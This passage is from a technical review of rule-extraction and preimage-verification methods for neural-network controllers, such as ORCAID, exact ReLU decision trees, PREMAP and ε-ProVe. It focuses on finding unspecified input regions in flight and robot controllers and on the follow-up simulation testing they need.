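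7. Run the rules in the simulator, find states where their output is far from the network's, sample around those states and refit. Stop when performance no longer improves.

In the mountain car task, a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to climb out of a valley. ORCAID reduced one network for this task to two rules. If any of three oblique conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position. Otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is the car's speed. The rules performed as well as the network.

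Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other surrogates on nine simulated control tasks. The decision tree works like VIPER without the weights. Cubist writes rules with one-input conditions and linear laws, and RuleFit combines many short rules into a single linear model. Each cell below gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's, its mean squared error on test data in thousandths, and its size, which is roughly the number of conditions and numerical values it contains.

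| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% / 17 / 24 | 99% / 20 / 185 | 97% / 22 / 49 | 82% / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 24 / 59 | 93% / 37 / 1,625 | 95% / 21 / 250 | 60% / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar lander | 90% / 71 / 316 | 39% / 102 / 4,099 | 88% / 64 / 1,161 | 79% / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84% / 15 / 19 | 85% / 7 / 848 | 82% / 8 / 27 | 78% / 13 / 61 |
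| Double pendulum | 103% / 12 / 146 | 5% / 42 / 4,147 | 69% / 12 / 1,595 | 7% / 43 / 94 |
| Reacher | 80% / 3 / 457 | 56% / 7 / 3,328 | 81% / 2 / 4,820 | 42% / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90% / 59 / 62 | 95% / 58 / 2,384 | 101% / 36 / 2,761 | 87% / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89% / 51 / 720 | 17% / 56 / 4,238 | 86% / 46 / 850 | 85% / 77 / 287 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% / 51 / 3,215 | 47% / 72 / 6,032 | 85% / 42 / 7,500 | 46% / 81 / 721 |

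ORCAID's clearest advantage is that its models are smaller than Cubist's and the decision tree's on every task. Cubist has lower test error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, although the paper presents ORCAID as more accurate than the alternatives.

Test error is also a poor guide to behaviour in the closed loop, because it is an average and does not show whether the errors fall in states where they matter. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the decision tree's error is only a tenth higher than ORCAID's, but the tree achieves 17% of the network's return and ORCAID achieves 89%. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist have the same error but very different returns.

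Oblique rules are also harder to compare with a specification. One split that ORCAID found for the pendulum is

0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60,

where y is one coordinate of the pendulum's tip and ω its rotation speed, both scaled. The condition sets no single lower limit on ω. The limit is 0.62 when y = 0 and 0.37 when y = 1. To compare such a rule with a written range for ω, an engineer must first calculate the smallest and largest ω that its conditions allow together. This is a routine calculation for a computer, but the engineer can no longer read the answer off the page.

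Even so, the rules helped find weaknesses in the networks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from one part of the input space, mirrored them into another part where symmetry suggests the same behaviour should work, and let them override the network there. If the return rose, the network's own behaviour in that part had been worse than the mirrored rules. In the swimmer task, 61% of these tests raised the return, the best by 4.2%. The test can be used without a written requirement for the region, as long as there is a reason to expect symmetry.

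### How closely other surrogates agree

Published fidelity figures vary widely, partly because researchers give their surrogates different inputs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that coordinate five to seven simulated drones. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw measurements reached 78.2% fidelity. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in radio range, fidelity rose to 97.9% on 20,000 held-out examples. If the tree differs from the network equally often in use, it will choose a different action about four times in a 200-step run.

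The designed features also make the rules harder to compare with a specification. Specifications usually give ranges for measurements such as position and speed, so engineers must translate a rule about the distance to the nearest target back into those terms. At a maximum depth of 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 leaves, and each leaf is a rule to translate.

A larger surrogate can be less faithful than a smaller one. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a decision tree with 199 nodes to a network that switches connections in a power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, did so in 63.3%. The researchers think the forest averaged over inconsistent labels, because they had sampled the training actions from the network's probabilities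 instead of always taking the most likely action.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the input space into Voronoi cells, as the DCS does, and fits a linear law in each cell. The method adds cells where the network's estimate of future reward shows that the current law performs badly. On a lunar lander task, about 56 laws achieved a return of 154.8, compared with the network's 161.8. On a two-legged walker, about 117 laws achieved 226, compared with 313. When the researchers placed new cells at random instead, the walker needed more than three times as many laws and had a lower return.

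One of their mountain car laws shows how a surrogate can raise a false alarm. In the cell centred on position −0.880 and speed 0.002, the force is

F = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660.

At the centre of the cell, the rule gives F as about 1.3, but the task only allows forces between −1 and 1, and the network's outputs stay within those limits. An engineer who compared the rule's conclusion with the intended outputs would report an out-of-range output that the network never produces. Engineers should therefore run the controller itself on that input before reporting any finding from a surrogate.

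A surrogate can also have high fidelity without capturing what makes the network good at its task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Several matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model fitted directly to that data.

### Perfect fidelity and a missing fault

The one-input controller introduced earlier, whose command reverses above x = 3, shows what sampled rules can miss. If every recorded input lies between 0 and 2, the controller's output always equals its input, and any method that fits linear laws will find a single rule:

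u = x.

The rule has zero error on the training data and on any test data from the same range, but at x = 4 the rule gives 4 and the controller outputs −2.

The box rules from the NASA project would have stopped at 2 and left a gap above it. A decision tree leaves no gaps because every input leads to some leaf, and ORCAID's conditions also cover the whole input space. Their outermost rules extend past any specified range, whether or not the controller ever ran there, so gaps and overruns no longer work as warning signs of an unspecified region. Engineers can restore the gap by storing the smallest and largest sampled values of every input with each rule and treating the rule as untested beyond them.

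Repeating the extraction in the loop may not help either. VIPER and ORCAID both run the surrogate to find new states, but the rule u = x gives the same commands as the controller between 0 and 2. With gusts of up to 1 degree, the aircraft stays in that range under both the rule and the controller, so the extra runs add no inputs above 2.

ORCAID adds noise around its cluster centres, so its samples reach a little further. Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to x from 0 to 2, and one cluster centre is at x = 1.8. The noise that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used for their simpler tasks has a standard deviation of 0.15, or 0.3 degrees on this scale. About a quarter of the samples from this cluster would lie above 2, so the rules could show the output starting to fall. Only about one in 30,000 would lie above 3, where the command reverses. With the standard deviation of 0.01 that they used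 for the half-cheetah, practically no sample would lie above 2.

They kept the samples near visited states because sampling the whole input space at random "scales poorly with dimension". This suits their aim of explaining how a controller performs its task, but an engineer looking for unspecified regions needs different samples.

### How much a sample can establish

Suppose engineers test N independent inputs and find no violation of some requirement. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For 20,000 inputs, that limit is 0.015%, so a controller that issues one command per second, as on the InnoCube satellite, could still violate the requirement about 13 times a day.

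The bound holds only if the inputs are independent. Successive states in one run are not, so it is safer to count whole runs. Bastani and colleagues recorded 50 perfect games for their toy Pong network, which only limits its chance of losing a game to about 6%. Deproost and colleagues collected 100 runs for each surrogate, so an event that occurs in none of them could still occur in 3% of runs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. For the one-input controller, even a million samples between 0 and 2 set no limit on violations above 2.

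Coverage figures can mislead for a similar reason. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define the completeness of a set of rules as the share of example inputs that the rules cover. Boxes drawn around all the examples score 100%, however much of the input space they leave out. The omitted share grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the rules together span 90% of the range of each input, they cover at most this share of the volume:

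| Number of inputs | Largest share covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 7, as in the NASA flight data | 0.9^7 ≈ 48% |
| 17, as in the half-cheetah | 0.9^17 ≈ 17% |
| 39, as in the InnoCube controller | 0.9^39 ≈ 1.6% |

Much of the missing volume may consist of combinations that never occur, so its size does not measure danger.

### Sampling beyond the specified range

Engineers can deliberately sample outside the specified range. They need only the controller, not a simulator or an aircraft, because they can enter any numbers and read the output. If they sample the one-input controller between 0 and 4, a tree with linear leaves can find a split at x = 2 and add a second rule: if x is above 2, then u = 6 − 2x. This rule applies only outside the specified range, and engineers can easily see from it that the output falls as x rises.

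With more inputs, testers can widen every range by a margin. Adding 10% at each end of seven ranges makes the volume 1.2^7, or about 3.6, times as large, so 72% of random samples from the widened box fall outside the specified range. Hitting a particular region is harder. A fault that spans 30% of each of seven ranges fills about 0.02% of the volume, and about 14,000 random samples give a 95% chance of hitting it. With 17 inputs, the same chance requires more than two billion samples. Random sampling is therefore practical for a controller with a few inputs, but with many it will find only large regions.

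Adaptive queries can make better use of samples than random ones. A search program can look for inputs where the surrogate and the controller disagree most, add them to the data and refit the surrogate. The search still needs a reasonable starting point. For the one-input controller and the rule u = x, the disagreement is zero between 0 and 2, so a search that starts there and takes small steps can't tell which direction increases it. At x = 2.1, the disagreement is 0.3 and grows steadily as x increases, so points just outside the specified range are an obvious choice for starting the search.

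It also helps to fit a separate surrogate to each region of interest. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that a simple model that cannot approximate a complex one everywhere may do so closely over a small enough region. A few readable rules for speeds just above the specified maximum could be more useful than a single large tree for the whole input space.

However engineers choose the samples, they should report fidelity by region. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the overall error as a weighted average:

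D = μ(A₁)D₁ + μ(A₂)D₂ + … + μ(A_K)D_K.

D_k is the surrogate's error in region A_k, and μ(A_k) is the share of test inputs in that region. If 995 of 1,000 test inputs lie in the specified range, and the surrogate matches the controller on all 995 but on none of the other five, its fidelity is 99.5% overall and 0% outside the range.

Burger measured this effect on a network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. For each of 50 points where the network was almost undecided, he fitted a surrogate to random samples around the point and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 overall but 0.1094 close to the chosen point. Only about 4% of the test samples lay that close, so the larger error there had little effect on the average. Because the network was a classifier, the gap may be a different size for controllers,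 but an average can hide a larger error in a small region for any surrogate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give one average test error per task, and Farooq and Iqbal give one fidelity figure for held-out examples. Neither number measures how well the surrogate would do on unspecified inputs.

Random sampling also produces inputs that cannot occur. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, for example by making a capital gain negative. Using noise that preserved the correlations between the variables did not lower this share. Samples around flight data could likewise combine a speed, an altitude and an air pressure that never occur together. Engineers should separate the physically impossible samples from the possible ones before fitting rules, or much of the surrogate's detail will describe states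 the aircraft can never be in. They should not discard the impossible samples altogether, because a faulty sensor could send the controller such a combination.

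## Can rules be computed from the network itself, over the whole input range?

An engineer who has a network's weights can compute rules from them without running the controller, so the rules are not limited to sampled inputs. In a *ReLU network*, whose hidden units all have the form max(0, x), as in the one-input controller, these rules can match the network exactly at every input, but the number of rules is a problem.

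### Why a ReLU network is a finite list of rules

Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is *on* and outputs it. Otherwise the unit is *off* and outputs zero. If an engineer fixes which units in the network are on, every first-layer output is either zero or a linear function of the inputs. Weighted sums of linear functions are also linear, so the same is true of every later layer, and the whole network computes a single linear function of the inputs.

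The on/off pattern also determines where that law applies. For the pattern to hold, the sum must be above zero at each unit that is on and zero or less at each unit that is off. Each condition cuts the input space along a flat boundary, so the inputs that meet all of them form a *polyhedron*, a region with flat sides. The resulting rule is that if the input is in this polyhedron, the output follows this linear law. A network with n hidden units has 2^n on/off patterns, so the list of rules is finite, and every input falls under exactly one of them.

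The one-input controller, u = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2), has two units and so four patterns:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 2) | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | u = 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 2 | u = x |
| on | on | x > 2 | u = x − 3(x − 2) = 6 − 2x |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and x > 2 | none: impossible |

The three possible rules cover every value of x. The law u = 6 − 2x, which contains the reversal, applies only outside the specified range of 0 to 2. The rule for x ≤ 0 shows another unspecified region. When the nose is above its target, x is negative and the controller makes no correction, and nobody has decided whether that is acceptable.

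An engineer can also use the same list in reverse to find the *preimage* of a set of outputs, meaning all the inputs that produce those outputs. For negative outputs, the engineer solves u < 0 for each rule. When x is below 0, the output is zero, and when x is from 0 to 2, the output is never negative. When x is above 2, solving 6 − 2x < 0 gives x > 3, so the preimage is every x above 3.

Networks with smoothly curved activation functions have no exact list of this kind. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) replaces each curve with straight segments before extracting rules, which makes the analysis possible but introduces some approximation.

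### How the number of rules grows

Most on/off patterns are impossible when a network has few inputs. In a space with d dimensions, n flat cuts produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cuts from n. For one input and two units this gives 1 + 2 = 3, the number of rules above. Within each piece, the units of the next layer make flat cuts again, so the limits for successive layers multiply. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, used this argument to limit the size of a decision tree that reproduces a network.

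| Inputs | Hidden layers | On/off patterns | Most pieces possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one of 2 units | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | two of 32 units | 1.8 × 10^19 | 279,841 |
| 4 | two of 8 units | 65,536 | 26,569 |
| 4 | two of 64 units | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| 8 | two of 64 units | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^19 |

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit on the number of pieces grows as a power of the layer width, with an exponent of roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. Doubling the width of a network with two hidden layers multiplies the limit by about 16 with two inputs and about 256 with four. A trained network may have far fewer pieces than the limit, but an engineer cannot rely on that before doing the computation.

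### Exact decision trees

Chang and colleagues build their tree from the weights instead of fitting it to data. Their method applies to networks that choose between fixed actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, by giving each action a score and taking the highest:

1. Start at the root of the tree with the whole input space.
2. Find a hidden unit that is on for some inputs in the current region and off for others. Split the region where the unit's sum is zero.
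3. When no such unit remains, find two actions that each score highest somewhere in the region. Split where their scores are equal.
4. When one action scores highest throughout the region, make the region a leaf.

Before each split, the algorithm checks that both sides contain at least one input, which removes impossible branches as the tree grows. The check is a *linear program*, a problem with only linear conditions that computers solve quickly. Chang and colleagues proved that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every input, with no limit on input size. Every tree in their tests took less than 60 seconds to build.

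They then compared how long it took to verify the networks and the trees on two of the tasks described earlier. In MountainCar, they checked whether a car starting at rest in a narrow band of positions would reach the hilltop within 200 steps. Verifying the tree took as little as one twenty-first of the time needed for the network. In CartPole, over 25 steps, verifying the tree was at most twice as fast. Trees are faster to verify because the logical formula for a network needs an extra variable for each hidden unit, whereas a tree's conditions refer directly to the inputs.

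Verification remains hard despite the speed-up. When the researchers put every step into a single problem, they could verify a MountainCar network with one hidden unit for up to 38 steps within their limit of 60,000 seconds, and its equivalent three-leaf tree for up to 64. In CartPole, they could not get past 10 steps with either form. However, because the tree is exactly equivalent to the network, engineers can verify the tree and install the network, which they cannot do with VIPER's fitted trees.

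For controllers with continuous outputs, each leaf must hold a linear control law instead of an action. Logemann and Veith build such trees layer by layer in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*. The engineer can set a lower and an upper bound on every input, and their method removes all branches outside those bounds.

Their main test was a controller for a simulated medium-voltage power grid. It reads the voltages at ten points and sets the active and reactive power of a solar inverter to keep the voltages near their nominal value. The exact tree has only two nodes, and nearly all the simulated data fall in one of them. For nearly all of those data, the controller therefore computes two weighted sums of the ten voltages, which a fixed curve and a limiter then turn into settings. Logemann and Veith note that the largest weight for reactive power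 belongs to the inverter's own connection point, as in a simple hand-designed controller. That weight is 0.019, but two other points have weights of 0.018, so this is weak evidence that the network learned the same strategy.

The tree is small partly because the researchers restricted the inputs to the box spanned by the simulated data, so it is exact only for voltages like those the controller had already received. In the same grid without the controller, voltages exceeded the upper limit of 1.2 times nominal, and fell to zero when the simulator disconnected the affected points. A reading of zero is a plausible input after a fault, but a box around well-controlled runs would exclude it. Logemann and Veith acknowledge that the method still needs testing on larger input ranges and on controllers with more inputs and outputs.

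Exact polyhedra are hard to read, so the method also computes the largest box that fits inside each one. The box is always accurate because every input in it follows the law of that polyhedron, whereas the NASA boxes could extend into a neighbouring cell. However, the box leaves out part of the polyhedron. In a two-dimensional example, the largest box fills 59.4% of its polygon, and the simplified rules leave the rest uncovered even though the exact rules cover it.

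Another of their aids is a graph that connects neighbouring regions and shows how much the linear law changes between them, so an engineer can find abrupt changes in control. The measure is based on the angle between the two lists of coefficients but ignores sign, so it gives u = x and u = −x a difference of zero, although one is the reverse of the other. Keeping the sign would let an engineer find such reversals.

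### Starting from a forbidden output

An engineer worried about one kind of output can compute its preimage directly instead of extracting all the rules. This can require much less computation.

An early version of this idea works with intervals. In the mid-1990s, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gave every unit in a network a lower and an upper bound, and used linear programs to tighten them forwards and backwards through the layers. To prove a rule, the method assumes that its conclusion is false and looks for a contradiction. The one-input controller can illustrate this. The claim is that if x is between 0 and 2.6, then u is never negative:

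1. Assume that u is negative for some x in this range.
2. Going forwards, ReLU(x − 2) is at most 0.6.
3. Going backwards, u can be negative only if ReLU(x) is less than 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so x must be below 1.8.
4. Going forwards again, ReLU(x − 2) is zero for any x below 1.8. Then u = ReLU(x), which cannot be negative, and the assumption fails.

Thrun starts with a rule that covers a single input, which is trivially correct, and enlarges the box of inputs it covers for as long as the rule can be proved correct. In a test on a robot arm with five joints, the rules described positions in which the arm would not hit its table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint is at or below 90.5 degrees and the third is at or below 27.3 degrees. This rule covered 17.1% of the possible positions by volume.

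The remaining positions were much harder to cover. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the volume, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which these figures contradict. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so boxes near it have to be small, and no finite number of them can fill the space completely. Corbett-Clark later called rules with sides parallel to the input axes "intrinsically poor" at describing the boundaries that networks form.

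Slanted conditions avoid much of this waste. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) describes a method for answering questions such as "What makes the cart go left?" The method starts from a set of outputs and works back one layer at a time. At each layer it looks for a simple condition that includes every value leading to those outputs and excludes sampled values that lead elsewhere. The result is an *outer approximation*, which contains the whole preimage and possibly some other inputs. An *inner approximation* contains only inputs from the preimage but may omit some.

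For the one-input controller, the preimage of negative outputs is x > 3. An outer approximation might be x > 2.5 and an inner one x > 3.4. The specified range ends at 2, outside the outer approximation, so no specified input can produce a negative command. Every input above 3.4 is in the inner approximation and therefore produces one. Inputs between 2.5 and 3.4 remain undecided until the engineer refines the approximations.

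On the cart-pole task, Dathathri and colleagues computed an outer approximation for each action in under five minutes. Each approximation consisted of two half-spaces, so one of two linear conditions had to hold. A controller built from these conditions achieved a perfect score. The method becomes slow for wide networks. In a two-input test with up to 20 units per layer, the running time grew exponentially with width but almost linearly with depth.

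### PREMAP: inner and outer approximations by splitting

Later methods handle wider networks by replacing each uncertain unit with two straight lines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, begin with a box of inputs chosen by the user. If a unit's sum h can range from a negative number L to a positive number H within the box, then

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ H(h − L)/(H − L),

for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines for the units gives linear lower and upper limits on the output. The inputs that satisfy the requirement even under the less favourable limit form an inner approximation of the preimage. Those that satisfy it under the more favourable limit form an outer one.

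For the one-input controller and the box from 0 to 4, ReLU(x) equals x throughout. The other unit's sum, x − 2, ranges from −2 to 2, so ReLU(x − 2) is at most x/2. With α = 1, it is at least x − 2. The output therefore satisfies

−0.5x ≤ u ≤ 6 − 2x.

The upper limit is negative when x is above 3, so every input from 3 to 4 certainly gives a negative command. The lower limit is negative for every x above 0, so the outer approximation covers almost the whole box and is of little use.

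PREMAP improves poor approximations by splitting the box. Splitting this box at its midpoint, x = 2, gives a lower half where the second unit is always off and an upper half where it is always on. This removes all uncertainty, so both approximations become the exact answer within the box, from 3 to 4. In larger networks, the program repeatedly splits the region where it estimates the largest error, and adjusts α to enlarge the inner approximation or shrink the outer one. It can split a region by an input's range or by whether a hidden unit is on or off.

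The program estimates volumes from random samples to choose its splits and decide when to stop. The linear limits hold for every input, so the sampling does not weaken the approximations themselves. However, a statement such as "covers 90% of the preimage" is an estimate.

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on nine small networks, each with 21 hidden units, for avoiding vertical collisions between aircraft. The exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and produced 131 polyhedra. PREMAP found an inner approximation in 10.8 seconds, covering about 91% of the preimage with 15 polyhedra. Its outer approximation took one second and exceeded the preimage by about 4%.

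They also tested three controllers that were too large for the exact method. The targets were an inner approximation covering at least 75% of the preimage and an outer one no more than 25% too large. These are the results for the widest boxes tested:

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden layers | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | two of 64 | 66 polyhedra, 31 s | 22 polyhedra, 11 s |
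| Lunar lander | 8 | two of 64 | 97 polyhedra, 76 s | 90 polyhedra, 72 s |
| Aircraft joining a leader | 8 | two of 256 | 677 polyhedra, 590 s | 43 polyhedra, 42 s |

Ten minutes is a short time for analysing a flight controller, but these boxes cover only parts of the input space. For the aircraft controller, tripling the range of one position raised the number of polyhedra in the inner approximation from 211 to 677. If the amount of computation stayed proportional to volume, doubling all eight ranges would multiply it by 256. The method could therefore extend one or two inputs well past their specified limits, but extending all of them at once would be much harder.

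### Listing every safe and unsafe region

A conventional verifier reports whether a network can violate a requirement and, if it can, usually gives one example. A network with a single small fault can therefore fail the same test as one with faults throughout its input range. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) instead set out to list all the input regions where a requirement holds, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. The same method can list the regions where the requirement fails.

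One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. With inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the network is

y = 7 ReLU(3b − 2a) − ReLU(4a − b),

and the requirement is that y is never negative. When both units are on, y = 22b − 18a, which is negative if b is less than 9a/11. Checking the other patterns gives the same boundary for the whole square. The requirement fails in a triangle that fills about 41% of it.

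An exact list is impractical for larger networks because the problem is *#P-hard*. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a logical formula has, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. Computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve such problems in time that grows only as a power of their size. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) therefore uses an approximate list of unsafe regions while training a safety certificate, a network whose output marks which states of a system are safe.

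The 2024 method, ε-ProVe, replaces proof with sampling inside each box:

1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. If every output meets the requirement, label the box safe. If every output violates it, label the box unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat.
4. Stop splitting when the sides of a box reach a minimum length, ε.

In the hand-worked example, the whole square contains both kinds of input. After one cut through each range, the quarter with a below 0.5 and b above 0.5 is entirely safe. The other three quarters cross the slanted boundary and need more cuts.

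The guarantee comes from the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule for testing. If more than 0.5% of a box violated the requirement, the chance of all 3,500 samples passing would be less than 0.995^3,500, or about 2 in 100 million. That is small enough that, with up to 10,000 boxes, an engineer can be at least 99.9% confident that no box labelled safe has more than 0.5% in violation.

| Network | Safe regions listed | Safe share found | Time | Safe share by another method |
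|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first network | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact, 234 minutes) |
| Two inputs, second network | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact, 196 minutes) |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (a million samples) |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (a million samples) |

Random sampling of the whole range gives the safe share faster than ε-ProVe, but it doesn't show where the safe regions are. For another ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues labelled the entire range safe after checking a single box, and a conventional verifier confirmed the result.

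Without that confirmation, the label would have been weaker than it sounds. Suppose the only violation is the fault from the earlier sampling example, which fills about 0.02% of the volume. The 3,500 samples miss it nearly half the time, and the method then labels the whole range safe without splitting it. The guarantee permits this, because it allows violations in up to 0.5% of each box, but an engineer searching for an unspecified region would have missed the fault. The percentage also refers to volume, not time in use, so a controller's inputs could stay in the failing 0.5% for most of a flight.

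The method's separate guarantee about how much of the safe area it finds is of little use for controllers with many inputs. With every input scaled from 0 to 1, the guarantee requires ε^d to be greater than 0.005, where d is the number of inputs. For two inputs, ε must exceed 0.07, but for five it must exceed 0.35. The guarantee also assumes that the safe area divides into boxes at least three times as wide as ε. With five inputs, such boxes would be wider than the full input range. Reducing ε to 0.1 with five inputs would take about 1.6 million samples per box. The close agreement in the table is therefore experimental evidence for a few networks and does not follow from the theorem.

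### What each method gives a reviewer

| Method | What the reviewer reads | Share of the examined inputs covered | Network handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree (Chang and colleagues) | slanted conditions, one action per leaf | all, exactly | 2 inputs, two layers of 32 |
| Exact tree (Logemann and Veith) | slanted conditions, linear laws | all, exactly | 10 inputs, small tree |
| Validity intervals (Thrun) | boxes with proven conclusions | 84.4% after 10,000 rules | 5 hidden units |
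| Inverse abstraction (Dathathri and colleagues) | a few slanted conditions | outer or inner approximation | up to 20 units per layer in timing tests |
| PREMAP (Zhang and colleagues) | up to hundreds of polyhedra | at least 75% of the preimage in the controller tests | 8 inputs, two layers of 256 |
| ε-ProVe (Marzari and colleagues) | hundreds or thousands of boxes | most of the safe area, without proof for each box | 22 inputs, two layers of 64 |

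Thrun's boxes are the easiest rules for a reviewer to read and compare with written ranges, because each condition concerns a single input. Slanted conditions are more compact but, as with ORCAID, the reviewer needs a linear program to find the range of each input they allow. With hundreds of polyhedra, only software can make the comparison, and the reviewer has to concentrate on the few regions it reports.

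For finding unspecified regions, it matters more whether the method needs a forbidden output. PREMAP and ε-ProVe need one, but there are no requirements outside the specified range to supply it. An engineer can invent one, such as "the command must never be negative", which reveals the reversal above x = 3 but not the weakening correction between 2 and 3, where the command is still positive. The exact list of rules includes u = 6 − 2x for everything above 2, so engineers can see the output falling without first forbidding it. Exact rules are therefore the better choice for a controller small enough to have a manageable list. For a larger one, engineers have to decide which outputs would be dangerous and search for those.

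Engineers also have to decide where to search. Chang and colleagues' tree covers the whole input space, but PREMAP and ε-ProVe examine only the box they are given, and Logemann and Veith relied on bounds to keep their tree small. If an engineer runs PREMAP on the one-input controller with the specified range of 0 to 2 as its box, the program will correctly report that no input gives a negative command. The reversal appears only if the box extends beyond 3. A sensible choice is the full range of values the input interface can deliver, including readings from a faulty sensor, with a narrower box only for inputs where the full range takes too much computation to analyse.

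## What simulation and testing should follow when a region is found?

When a rule extends beyond the specified range, engineers have to find out whether it is accurate there, whether the aircraft can reach those inputs, and how much harm would follow. The cheapest order of work is:

1. Run the controller on inputs throughout the region and compare its outputs with the rule.
2. Simulate the closed loop with strong disturbances, faulty sensors and damage, to see whether it enters the region.
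3. If it does, measure how far the aircraft departs from its target and whether it recovers.
4. Choose a remedy, or record why the region needs none.

### From a rule to a consequence

One rule for the one-input controller was that if x is between 1.5 and 2.6, then u is between 0.8 and 2. Running the controller at x = 2.2 and x = 2.6 gives u = 1.6 and u = 0.8, which agrees with the rule. These runs take almost no effort, so the engineer should keep testing above x = 2.6, where the reversal appears.

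In the undamaged loop, gusts of up to 1 degree never take the drop above 2. Suppose damage to a control surface halves the effect of every command, so that each command reduces the drop by only a quarter of the command's value. Starting from x = 2, gusts of 1 degree now raise the drop to 2.5, then 3.25, then about 4.4.

A faulty sensor can cause the same problem in still air. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too high and the true drop is 1.5, the controller receives 3.5 and outputs −1, which increases the drop to 2. The drop then grows to 3 and then to 5.

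With a working sensor and no damage, the aircraft recovers slowly from drops between 2 and 3 but does not recover from drops above 3, so the part of the region above 3 is more urgent. A drop of 2.5 shrinks to 2 and then 1 once the gusts stop, but a drop of 3.5 grows to 4, 5 and 7.

*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned aircraft controllers against damage in a similar way, using sets of 1,000 simulated flights. In some, one actuator jams at a random moment, including at positions between those used in training. In others, an actuator flutters for 1 to 10 seconds, a fault that training never included. The tests record both the average and the largest distance from the intended path. The largest distance is more informative for an unspecified region, because a brief loss of control may have little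 effect on the average over a long, otherwise calm flight.

### NASA's search for an undefined number

*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) combined testing, rule learning and formal analysis to study a later design from NASA's adaptive flight control project, in which networks that learn in flight add a correction to the output of a conventional controller. The researchers used a 2001 research model of the design and planted no faults in it.

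They varied 11 *gains*, the numbers that set how strongly a controller responds or how fast a network learns. Eight belonged to the conventional controller and three to the networks. They divided each gain's range into five bins, which gives about 49 million combinations (5^11). Their 487 runs covered every combination of bins for every set of three gains. Each run simulated 10 seconds of flight in steps of 0.005 seconds, while the pilot moved the controls one way and then the other in roll, pitch and yaw at once.

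The researchers had no requirements document, so they checked for behaviour that would be wrong in almost any aircraft. Their list included a roll rate above 200 degrees per second, a height change of more than 1,000 feet between two steps, and any output that was infinite or undefined. Slightly over half of the runs failed and produced undefined numbers, which a computer stores when a calculation has no answer, such as zero divided by zero.

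A program called TAR3 then searched for ranges of the gains that made this failure more likely. It could combine up to four gains in a rule but found only one that mattered, a roll gain in the conventional controller. The tests varied this gain, normally 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. Between 0.54 and 0.60, fewer than 10% of runs succeeded. Below 0.54, failures and successes were about equally common, and no range was safe.

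If the runs were spread evenly over the gain's range, about 58 of them fell between 0.54 and 0.60, and these account for only about a fifth of the failures. An engineer who kept the gain below 0.54 would still have seen the controller fail in roughly half of the tests.

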